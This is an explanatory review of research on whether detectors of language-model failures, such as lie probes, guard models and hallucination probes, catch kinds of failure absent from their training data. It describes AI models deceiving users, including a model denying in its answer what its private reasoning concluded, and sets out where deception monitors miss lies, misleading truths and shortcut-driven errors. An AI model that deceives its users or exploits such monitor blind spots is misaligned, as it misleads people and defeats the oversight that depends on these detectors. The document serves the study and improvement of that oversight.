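# Can Detectors Trained on Known AI Failures Catch New Kinds?

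## Failure detectors, and what makes a failure new

A failure detector is a program that scores a language model's input, output or internal state for signs of a particular failure. AI developers use detectors to block dangerous answers, pick out conversations for human review and audit models. To build most detectors, people collect and label examples of a failure, then train a classifier to separate them from ordinary behaviour. These detectors often do well on failures that resemble their training examples, but they may miss kinds of failure that the examples didn't include. This matters in practice because models and their users keep going wrong in new ways.

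Much of the research has focused on three failures. Hallucination is invented content presented as fact; *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists fabricated names, dates and citations as examples. Deception is misleading someone on purpose, as when a model concludes in its private reasoning that its user is a woman, then says it has no idea when the user asks if it knows their gender. Harmful output is content that a developer's rules forbid, such as instructions for making a bomb.

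### How a detector is built

To build a detector, developers collect examples, label them, fit a classifier and choose a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed detectors Google now runs on its Gemini models. The team gathered and labelled attack prompts and harmless ones, ran them through Gemini 2.5 Flash and recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. At a chosen layer, each token (a word or piece of a word) yields one list of numbers, x. The simplest classifier multiplies each list by a learned list of weights, w, and averages over the prompt's n tokens, so the score is (1/n) Σ w·x. Training adjusts w so that attacks score high and harmless prompts score low. The system raises an alarm when a score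 exceeds the threshold. The team set the threshold on a separate batch of data by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counting most.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run, since the monitored model has to compute the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model that does the same job about as well. Probes can also score units smaller than a whole prompt. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), the training labels mark which names and other entities a model invented. The probe gives every token a probability, and an entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

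A guard model is a separate language model trained to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the developers of the Qwen models, shows how much work goes into the training examples. The team wrote a policy with nine categories of harm, from violence to copyright violation, split these into finer topics, and had language models write prompts for each. Adding human-annotated data brought the collection to more than 1.19 million samples. To keep the guard from learning a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to harm), the team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones that had the same structure, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the word "make" would not predict the label. Several Qwen models then voted on labels for the samples that had none.

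With this method, the list of categories limits what the guard can learn. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another guard trained on machine-written examples, says that coverage can be only as complete as the taxonomy is fine-grained. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that guards with a fixed list need new labels or new training when a new category of harm appears.

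A prompted judge is a general language model that gets a description of the failure and a transcript, with no training on labelled failures. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) gave GPT-5.5 Pro transcripts that included another model's private reasoning and asked how confident it was, from 0 to 10, that the model had lied. A grade of 8 or more counted as a detection. The distinction between guards and judges is now less clear, because some guard models are trained to apply whatever policy the prompt contains. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares its own classifier with three guard models of this kind, one guard model with a built-in policy, and three general models that receive a 14-category policy in the prompt.

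Deception is the hardest failure to label. Anyone can check a citation by looking it up, but Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so labelling one requires knowing what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by narrowing the target. It uses 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing falsehoods, in which the context alone should settle the label. In the false ones, the model contradicts something established earlier in the conversation or, occasionally, a well-known fact. The paper estimates that under 1% of the labels are wrong, and states that its detector does not target statements that are misleading but true.

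### Three degrees of novelty

Image recognition researchers have long distinguished two ways in which new data can differ from training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls them covariate shift, a change of setting or style, and semantic shift, the arrival of new classes. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), familiar objects at night are an example of covariate shift, and a bicycle is an example of semantic shift for a classifier with no bicycle category. For language model failures, it is useful to divide covariate shift further, because a change of subject and a change of manner are very different obstacles, as the example of lying shows.

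A failure is least new when only its source or topic changes. For example, a detector trained on lies about geography might be tested on lies about chemistry that are told in the same way. This kind of change seems to matter little. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes while varying four factors. The choice of factual statements in the training data explained 2.5% of the differences in performance, while the wording of the instruction that told the model to be honest or deceptive explained 70.6%.

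A new style of a known failure is harder to catch. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) studied lies told in role-play, for example by telling a model "You are a staunch flat-earther" and then asking whether the Earth is a globe. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half of them in the voice of 15 personas that included a medieval physician and an astrologer. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when true and false answers appeared under the same persona instruction, so that the instruction no longer indicated which answers were false.

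Whether that is a failure of the probes depends on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as its ordinary assistant self, because users get the same wrong information whatever the reason. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think it unclear whether a model playing a deceiver is deceiving anyone or just following instructions in a fiction. Cooney and colleagues note that a role-play prompt may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case it isn't lying and a probe that doesn't flag the statement is correct. The safety argument for the broad definition is good, but that definition changes the target from lies to falsehoods the model could have avoided.

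The largest step is to a new kind of failure, such as misleading with true statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, takes his example from an American perjury case, Bronston v. United States. When asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but it left the false impression that he had never had one himself. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones has no false sentence to detect here. When Berger tried such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, it flagged 83.5% of lies, 53.6% of misleading truths and 22.7% of honest answers. The probe still flagged misleading truths more often than honest answers, but it was much weaker on them than on lies, and its false alarms were far too frequent for practical use.

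Smith and colleagues suggest that a detector of known falsehoods could catch other kinds of deception if someone asks the model a follow-up question and checks the reply. Had the examiner asked Mr. Bronston whether he was leaving anything out, a "no" would have been an ordinary lie, the kind of statement such a detector is built to catch. Researchers also differ in how finely they divide deception into kinds. Natarajan and colleagues work with 16 types, including white lies, bluffs, forgeries and partial truths, while Hollinsworth and colleagues treat 28 families of data as instances of one kind, the knowing falsehood. When a paper reports that a detector works "out of distribution", it means that the detector works on data from other sources or of other kinds than its training data. The phrase can cover any of these degrees of novelty, so a good result on new topics is not evidence that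 a detector will catch new kinds of failure.

### Measuring a detector

AUROC, one of the two main measures in the literature, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. For each of ten datasets, Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on one part of the data and tested them on another, reaching at least 0.993 on nine of the datasets. A general-purpose probe, trained on simple facts with a generic instruction to be honest or deceptive, averaged 0.689 on the same ten. On one dataset, where models were pressured to contradict facts they knew, it scored 0.374, meaning it tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies.

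AUROC measures only the ranking, but a working system needs a threshold. The second measure, recall at a fixed false-positive rate, is the share of failures a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag a fixed share of harmless material. Cooney and colleagues set their probes to flag 1% of a model's replies to everyday instructions. The two measures can give very different results. On models trained to lie, one of their probes had an AUROC of 0.75, so its ranking was still informative. At the chosen threshold, however, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) was 0.52, barely above chance.

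Recall can also change substantially with the threshold. When the same team re-ran a well-known 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they found that the released code didn't compute the threshold as the paper described. Correcting the threshold, without changing the probe, lowered recall on a set of role-play lies from 96% to 73.2%.

In a hypothetical example, a company uses a detector to monitor 1,000,000 transcripts. Of these, 100 contain a known kind of failure, which was in the detector's training data, and 100 contain an unseen kind, which was not. The detector's threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate.

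| Transcripts | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known kind of failure | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Unseen kind of failure | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Harmless | 999,800 | 9,998 | 1% |

Reviewers have 10,123 alarms to read and will find 125 real failures, about one in every 81. The detector has caught 62.5% of all failures. Recall on a test set made only of known kinds is 95%, which is accurate for those kinds but leaves out the second row, where 70 of the 75 missed failures are. Reviewers won't find these misses in day-to-day operation either if they read only what the detector flags. Random flagging at this rate would catch about 1% of new kinds of failure, so the detector's 30% recall on them shows that it has learned something that carries over, though it still misses most of them.

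Excessive false alarms are an old problem in computer security. Stefan Axelsson described it for intrusion detection in 2000, and *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats his example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false-positive rate. Even if the test never misses a case, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson concluded that a usable detector needs a very low false-alarm rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still raised about one false alarm per hundred harmless events. This is why simply lowering the threshold is a poor way to catch unseen failures. At a 5% false-positive rate, the company above would have 50,000 false alarms to read.

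Adding a few cases of the weak kind to the test set does not solve the problem, because an average can hide them. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), most of the lies in the test data came from models instructed to deceive, and the detector separated those from truthful answers almost perfectly. The rest, 271 of 2,979 for a smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for a larger one, came without any such instruction, and the detector flagged only 9% and 2% of them. Missing all of them would have lowered overall recall by only nine and four percentage points. The paper does not treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, since the missed lies were subtle, but the misses still matter to anyone relying on the detector.

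### Held-out tests

Researchers fill in the second row of the table using a held-out test. They remove every example of one kind of failure from the training data, train the detector on the rest, and then score it on the removed kind together with harmless cases. They repeat this for each kind to see when detection extends to failures left out of training. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) used an early version of this test, leaving out one dataset at a time.

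The meaning of a result depends on what the researchers leave out of training. Leaving out a dataset mostly tests the detector on new topics. Kramár and colleagues left out attacks buried in long texts and known jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model break its rules). This tested new styles of a single failure, cyber misuse. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) left out whole types of lie. With the most training data and full access to the model's internals, its probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on the others.

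The held-out cases must also play no part in designing the detector, and this is easy to get wrong. When Natarajan and colleagues picked a single probe using a small validation sample, the average AUROC over their ten datasets rose from 0.689 to 0.721. It rose to 0.797 instead when they picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. They rightly present 0.797 as a ceiling, because nobody can choose a probe by its score on a failure that has not yet appeared.

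In every held-out test, the researcher already knew about the "unseen" kind of failure, because someone had to think of it, gather examples and label them before hiding them from the detector. Even a careful test therefore measures only transfer between failures that people have already recognised. Failures that nobody has noticed may well be different, perhaps because they are harder to notice.

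Smith and colleagues are most concerned with strategic deception, in which a system acts because of what it expects someone else to believe, as a bluffing poker player does. A dog that has learned to whine at the door to be let into the garden may fool its owner without considering what the owner believes. They argue that researchers lack examples of AI behaviour that they can confidently classify as strategic deception. They don't claim that detectors trained on simpler cases would miss it, only that nobody can currently check whether they would catch it.

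Deliberately building the missing examples helps only partly. Cooney and colleagues observe that to prove a model is lying, a researcher must first show that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. The test set then contains only lies that some method can expose. A lie-detection contest run by the research group EleutherAI had a similar bias. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports that the contest's lies often rested on factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. While working with AI agents on the research, the organisers saw how lies could instead enter through judgement calls and decisions about how to weigh evidence, where a judge weaker than the model might have nothing to check.

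## What theory says about learning from a sample of failures

Labelled examples of one kind of failure aren't enough by themselves to determine how a detector should treat another kind. Suppose a company trains a detector on invented citations and ordinary answers, but not on any summaries that leave out bad news. Those summaries might be failures, because the model omits bad news to mislead its users, or they might be harmless, because it is just keeping them short. The training data are the same in both cases, so training produces the same detector. If that detector flags such a summary with probability p, it misses a failure with probability 1 − p in the first case and raises a false alarm with probability p in the second. The two error rates add up to 1, whatever the training method and however many citations the company collects.

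If each of k new patterns could be harmful or harmless, there are 2^k possible ways to label them. Every detector's accuracy on the new patterns, averaged over all these labelings, is exactly 50%.

A developer can favour one world over another only by assuming something that links the kinds of failure. For a linear probe, the developer might assume that one set of weights gives high scores to both invented citations and misleading summaries and low scores to everything harmless, and that training on invented citations alone finds weights close to these. But the two kinds may share no signal, or training may not find the one they share.

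Learning theorists study a general form of this problem called domain adaptation, in which a learner gets labelled data from one source and has to do well on another. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes impossibility results by Ben-David and colleagues on three candidate assumptions:

- Every input has the same correct label in both sources.
- Some single rule, among those the learner can choose from, has a low error rate on both sources.
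- The rules in that set can barely distinguish the inputs of one source from those of the other.

The last two assumptions together are enough for learning. In the worst case the learner needs both, even if labels never change. A new kind of failure often breaks the last assumption, because it tends to look different from the training data.

### How a shortcut beats a real signal

Even if a shared signal exists, a detector may not learn it from training. In a made-up example, a training set has 1,000 lies and 1,000 truths. Every lie contains a claim of inability, such as "I can't access that file", and no truth does. The model's activations also contain a real signal of deception, which matches the label 80% of the time. Later, a new kind of lie appears without any claim of inability.

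| Rule | Training lies flagged | Training truths flagged | New lies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag claims of inability | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Flag the deception signal | 800 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |

A learner that minimises training errors will rely on claims of inability, because that signal makes no errors and the weaker one makes 400. It gets a perfect score if developers test it on more data from the same sources. But it misses every lie of the new kind, while the weaker signal would have caught 80%. That figure itself depends on a linking assumption, that the signal works equally well on the new kind. The weaker signal would be no use as an alarm on its own, because it flags a fifth of all truths.

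A linear detector with access to both features may still learn to use only the claim of inability. Write y for the label (+1 for a lie, −1 for a truth), s for the claim of inability and d for the deception signal, each also +1 or −1. The detector computes the score a·s + b·d. Its margin on an example is y(a·s + b·d), which is positive when the detector is right and larger when it is more clearly right. Because s always matches the label in this sample, the margin is a + b where d matches too and a − b where it doesn't. Any positive b therefore lowers the smallest margin, and for weights of a given overall size the smallest margin is largest when b is zero. Long training with the standard loss pushes a linear classifier towards this solution. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) traces shortcut learning to this tendency towards wide margins,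 and shows that it can happen even when the real feature predicts every label perfectly.

In practice, training usually stops while b is still a little above zero. New lies then score −a + b or −a − b, both negative, so the detector flags none of them. Its AUROC for new lies against truths is still 0.80, because the small remaining weight on the signal tends to score them above truths. Lowering the threshold to allow 1% false alarms doesn't help, because the 20% of truths that carry the signal get the same score as the lies that carry it.

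The remedy is to add training examples that break the pattern, such as honest claims of inability and lies that don't claim inability. A learner that can use only one feature would switch to the real signal once more than a fifth of the training examples broke the pattern. Qwen3Guard's paired bomb and cake prompts serve this purpose. But someone has to suspect the shortcut before they can add such examples, and researchers have found shortcuts in prompt classifiers already in use.

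Neural networks can do worse than the linear case suggests. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), a network may rely on an easily extracted feature even when another feature predicts the label better. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on data where the true label depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is on, but a simpler feature happens to correlate with the label. During training, the simpler feature eventually suppresses the true signal, and the paper proves that the simpler feature always dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible.

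*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) offers a more hopeful result. In its model, training on small random batches favours "core" features over shortcuts, while computing each step on the whole dataset favours shortcuts. However, the paper defines core features as strictly correct, so a deception signal that is right 80% of the time doesn't qualify. Batch size should also matter little for a linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights, because such a probe has a single best solution.

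### Learning from harmless examples alone

A detector trained only on harmless data learns what such data look like and flags everything else, so it can't pick up a shortcut from known failures. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues worked out when this is possible. In their setup, an algorithm receives n examples of normal data and is then tested on a mixture of normal and novel data. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error as n grows, at a guaranteed rate for every combination of normal and novel data under consideration.

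If every combination is allowed, no algorithm can do this. One reason is overlap, where the same output can be either harmless or a failure. "I don't know" may be an honest answer or an evasive one, and a detector that reads only the text receives the same input either way, though the activations might differ. Fang and colleagues found that the task can remain impossible even without overlap, and even for sets of rules simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. A finite sample of harmless data always has gaps, and nothing in the sample shows whether a gap contains unsampled harmless data or something new.

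They also found conditions under which learning works. If there are only finitely many possible distributions of normal data, learning is possible if and only if each distribution has a single detector that comes close to the best achievable error on every kind of novelty that might accompany it. This is another linking assumption, but it covers all the new kinds at once. For fully connected networks, when normal and novel data do not overlap, the condition is that the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts up to a fixed length meet this condition, but that helps little, since a learner could succeed by memorising every harmless text and flagging the rest. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

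A more practical condition is that novel data always lie more than some distance τ from normal data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies a cautious procedure that accepts an input only if it would count as normal in every scenario consistent with the sample. Under the distance condition, this procedure accepts everything within τ of a known harmless example and flags the rest. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the sample grows. Without the gap, assuming that normal and novel data never overlap is not enough, even with no limit on the number of examples.

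Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors do better than the theory predicts because real datasets are easier than the worst case. That may be true of photographs of different objects, but it is less convincing for the failures that matter most here, since a well-invented citation looks almost exactly like a real one. A novelty detector also flags harmless requests that nobody has made before, so even a perfect one would not separate failures from other new requests.

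Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, reached a similar result for hallucination. In their setting, the detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model can produce any given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the model ever hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct. They prove that this is possible only if the detector could also work out, from true statements alone, which of the candidate sets of truths is the real one, and that it can't do this for most collections of candidates.

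An argument that E. Mark Gold made in 1967 shows why. Suppose the model can produce every statement on an endless list, and either all of them are true or only the first few are. If the detector keeps receiving the same ten true statements, it must eventually conclude that only those ten are true and that the model hallucinates. Then an eleventh true statement arrives, and the detector has to start again. If the whole list is in fact true, an adversary can draw the wrong verdict from the detector for ever. (The paper's own example, in which each candidate set contains the multiples of some whole number, doesn't work, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers received eventually identifies the right set. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

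### Adding some labelled failures

Labelled errors reverse this result. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector given both true and false statements, correctly labelled, can always succeed in the long run. They take this as theoretical support for using expert feedback. But the detector in their proof only keeps a list of statements labelled false and checks whether the model can produce any of them. This works because every possible statement is eventually labelled, so every falsehood the model could produce ends up on the list. Until a falsehood is listed, the detector has no reason to suspect it. The theorem therefore supports collecting labelled errors, but it gives no reason to think that labels for some errors will help detect others.

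Labels for one kind of failure can make a detector worse at catching others. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data with detectors also trained on one labelled class of anomaly. In one experiment, the normal data were 6,000 small pictures of tops, and the labelled anomalies were 600 pictures of another garment. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of tops. The table shows the share of pictures of each garment flagged by one pair of methods, and the column headings give the training data.

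| Garment | Tops only | Tops and shirts | Tops and sneakers | Tops, shirts and sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |

Training on shirts greatly improved detection of shirts, pullovers and coats, but detection of boots fell from 92% to 29%. Training on sneakers improved detection of other footwear and did almost no harm to detection of other items. Ye and colleagues think the difference arises because shirts look like tops, so the detector has to change its scores a great deal to separate the two, which also changes its scores for everything else. Training on both labelled classes repaired most of the damage, though not for trousers. The same thing happened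 with misuse of radio spectrum, where training on one narrowband attack reduced the detector's recall on two wideband attacks from 99% to 38% and 50%.

The harm varied with the method. Training on shirts lowered recall on boots only from 98% to 90% for a detector that works by reconstructing its input. Pictures of clothes are also very different from a language model's activations, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, subtle failures that closely resemble good answers would be the riskiest ones to train on alone.

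The theorem in the same paper gives the number of test examples needed to estimate the difference in recall between two detectors to within ε. That number grows as 1/(α²ε²), where α is the share of anomalies in the test data, so the estimate needs about 100 times as many examples if anomalies make up 1% of the data instead of 10%. The theorem doesn't prove that labelled anomalies cause harm. It also assumes a representative sample of the anomalies that will occur in use, which a developer worried about unseen failures doesn't have.

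*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports a similar loss. A classifier trained with a broad collection of unrelated data as stand-in anomalies reached an AUROC of 0.98, while one trained on only some of the real anomalies reached 0.75. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) proposes mixing known anomalies with synthetic ones that fill the regions where normal data are sparse, and proves that neural network classifiers trained this way converge at the best possible rate. The paper describes this as the first theoretical guarantee for training with known anomalies. This training method should help most with new failures that look unusual, and less with those that look like ordinary answers.

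### Allowing the detector to abstain

A detector that is allowed to abstain doesn't have to commit to either of the two worlds. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test examples. The test examples may come from anywhere, including from an adversary who knows the classifier. The learner labels each test example or abstains. The main assumption is that a single rule, from a known class of limited complexity, correctly labels both the training and test examples.

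The algorithm, Rejectron, first fits a classifier to the training data. It then searches the class of rules for a rival that agrees with the classifier on all the training examples but disagrees on many test examples, and abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search until no rival disagrees on more than a small share of the remaining test examples. The true rule also fits the training data, so it is one of the possible rivals. When the search ends, the classifier can therefore be wrong on only a small share of the test examples it still labels.

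In the shortcut example, the classifier would flag claims of inability. Suppose the new lies have some feature that no training example has, and the class contains the rule "flag claims of inability and anything with this feature". This rule fits the training data equally well, so Rejectron abstains on the new lies if the test data contain enough of them. Abstaining shows only that rules that fit the training data disagree about these examples, so a person then has to check whether they are lies.

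The guarantee applies to a learner with n labelled and n unlabelled examples and a class of classifiers with VC dimension d, a standard measure of flexibility. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner mislabels at most a fraction 2ε of test examples and abstains on at most a fraction ε of examples like the training data, where ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n. For a linear probe on 4,000 activations, d is about 4,000, and reducing ε to 1% would take about 7.5 billion labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. This is a worst-case bound, so far fewer may be enough on real data.

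Abstentions on new data have no useful limit. If the test data look nothing like the training data, the learner may abstain on all of them, so failures it would have missed go to human reviewers instead. The guarantee also weakens when no rule in the class is perfect. If the best shared rule is wrong on 2% of both training and test data, no method can guarantee that errors and needless abstentions will both stay below 5%.

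Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on handwriting. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and tested them on an equal mix of lower-case letters and capitals. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides when to abstain without looking at the test data, had an error rate of 0.81%. When they replaced the capitals with thousands of near-copies of letters that a classifier had already got wrong, SelectiveNet's error rate rose to 76.78%. Their own method, which compares training and test examples, kept errors and needless abstentions low in both cases at a suitable threshold. A company that stores transcripts could realistically make this kind of comparison, at least after the fact.

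Later work has made the approach easier to compute, but it still needs a link between the known and new kinds of failure. Rejectron relies on a routine that finds the rule with the fewest errors, which can be very slow. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) discusses a coarser approach that accepts or rejects a whole test set and doesn't need this routine. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) filters individual examples, and its error bound depends on how well one rule can fit both training and test data. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), any guarantee against arbitrary change requires either assumptions about structure or permission to abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues use both, since they allow abstention and assume a single simple rule.

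### Worst cases and real failures

The impossibility results rule out methods that work in every possible world, including worlds that an adversary has arranged to defeat them. They don't imply that real failures are unrelated. Real failures often come from the same model and the same training, so they may well share internal signals. For instance, Berger's probe flagged misleading truths more than twice as often as honest answers, so lies and misleading truths seem to have had something in common in that case. Experiments can measure how often this happens by testing whether one rule fits several kinds of failure and whether training on some of those kinds finds that rule.

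Applying experimental results to kinds of failure that nobody has noticed requires a further assumption. Suppose kinds of failure arrive at random from a single pool, and researchers test a finished detector on k kinds that were absent from its training data. The next kind is equally likely to fall anywhere among them in order of difficulty, so the chance that it is harder to detect than all the others is 1/(k + 1), or about 6% for 16 kinds. But people probably notice the more obvious kinds first, which would make the real risk higher.

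## Experiments on unseen kinds of hallucination

Hallucination is a good place to look for links between kinds of failure, because people can check most answers against a source. Models hallucinate in at least three ways. First, they contradict or go beyond a text the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary stating that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the article reported that the agency had approved it. Second, they invent facts when answering from memory, such as a court case that never took place. Third, they make reasoning errors, such as a mistake partway through an algebra problem.

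An answer can be wrong in one of these ways and right in another. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998. The answer is true, but it counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the text. A detector has to compare the answer with the text to catch such errors, but for invented facts it needs some sign that the model lacks the knowledge.

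Even invented facts seem to come from more than one process. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) asked a model each trivia question 30 times. On some questions the model gave more than ten different answers, as if guessing. On others it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The researchers then trained probes to recognise each pattern from the model's activations for a single answer. Across four models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 for scattered answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for repeated wrong ones. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls the repeated errors "stubborn" and notes that methods that look for disagreement between answers miss them. A detector trained mostly on guesses may therefore do badly on mistakes the model makes confidently.

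### A rule that looks only at the task

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that much of a leading detector's score came from a shortcut. The paper studied RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked the hallucinations in 17,790 responses from six models. In each response, the model used a supplied text to do one of three tasks: answer a question, summarise a news story, or describe a business from a structured list of facts.

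The leading detector, ReDeEP, is based on the idea that hallucinations happen when a model's learned knowledge overrides the supplied text. It combines a measure of how much the model attends to that text with a measure of how far certain layers, thought to hold learned knowledge, change the prediction. With Llama-2 7B, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.733, or 0.746 in a second version. Dubanowska and colleagues compared it with a rule that flags every business description and nothing else, and the rule scored 0.712.

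The rule works because Llama-2 7B hallucinates far more often in business descriptions. The paper's precision figures imply the following counts for the test data.

| Task | Responses | Containing hallucinations | Flagged by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 150 | 123 | 150 |
| Question answering | 150 | 52 | 0 |
| Summaries | 150 | 51 | 0 |

The rule catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54%) and passes 197 of the 224 clean ones (88%). For a detector with only yes-or-no outputs, AUROC is the average of these two shares, which is 0.712. Within any one task, however, the rule can't separate hallucinated responses from clean ones. ReDeEP also does much worse within tasks, scoring 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions, where it ranks a clean response as the more likely hallucination more often than not. A linear probe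 on activations could separate the business prompts from the others perfectly, so the shortcut is easy to learn.

### Moving a probe to another dataset

A plain linear probe did better than ReDeEP on RAGTruth, with an overall score of 0.795, though only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. Dubanowska and colleagues then applied it to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where it scored 0.514. A probe trained on SQuAD itself reached 0.686, so the activations did contain a usable signal that the transferred probe missed. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth gave 0.448. (ReDeEP scored 0.516 on SQuAD, but it did no better after tuning on SQuAD, so that result isn't evidence about transfer.)

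This is a severe result, because SQuAD hardly counts as a new kind of failure. In both datasets the model answers from a supplied text, so mainly the source changed. But the labels also changed, because RAGTruth's annotators looked for unsupported content, while for SQuAD another language model compared each answer with a reference answer. An answer faithful to the passage could fail the SQuAD check, for example if it answered a slightly different question.

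The transferred probe may also have ranked answers better than its AUROC of 0.514 suggests. For the linear probes, the paper's AUROC figures almost equal the average recall on the two classes, which normally happens when someone computes AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. The accompanying figures also suggest that the transferred probe gave nearly every SQuAD answer the same verdict. If so, its threshold was wrong for the new data, and its scores might still have ranked the answers better than chance. Cooney and colleagues' lie probe had this problem. The detector would be useless to an operator without labels for the new data in either case, but a bad threshold is easier to fix than a missing signal.

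The team also trained probes on one RAGTruth task and tested them on the others. These are the linear probe's scores for Llama-2 7B:

| Tested on | Trained on question answering | Trained on business descriptions | Trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Business descriptions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Scores on unfamiliar tasks average 0.52, which is close to guessing. But scores on the training task average only 0.58, so the probes had learned little that could transfer. One cause may be that the team used the layer that worked best on all three tasks together, where recognising the task helps. With Llama-3 8B, some of the signal did carry over to question answering. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.74 on that task after training on it, and 0.63 and 0.61 after training on the other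 two. But the same method was close to guessing on business descriptions and summaries, whichever task it was trained on.

Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop trying to detect hallucination in general and choose narrow, well-defined targets, such as whether the model knows a particular entity or how it switches between a supplied text and its own memory. They also recommend comparing every new detector with naive rules and simple probes, tuning it on one dataset and testing it on another, and checking whether it can identify which part of an answer is wrong. They don't claim that general detection is impossible, and they accept that a narrower definition might transfer better.

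### Partial transfer between question sets

Orgad and colleagues had already found mixed results in 2024, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ten datasets. Reading activations at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, made their probes much more accurate. With one Mistral model, the AUROC was 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on maths when training and test questions came from the same dataset.

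When Orgad and colleagues moved probes between datasets, most scores stayed above 0.5, but the model's output probabilities alone, with no trained probe, did about as well in most cases. The scores therefore don't establish that the probes found a general signal of error. The probes beat that baseline mainly when the two datasets called on similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. The researchers infer that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness instead of a universal one.

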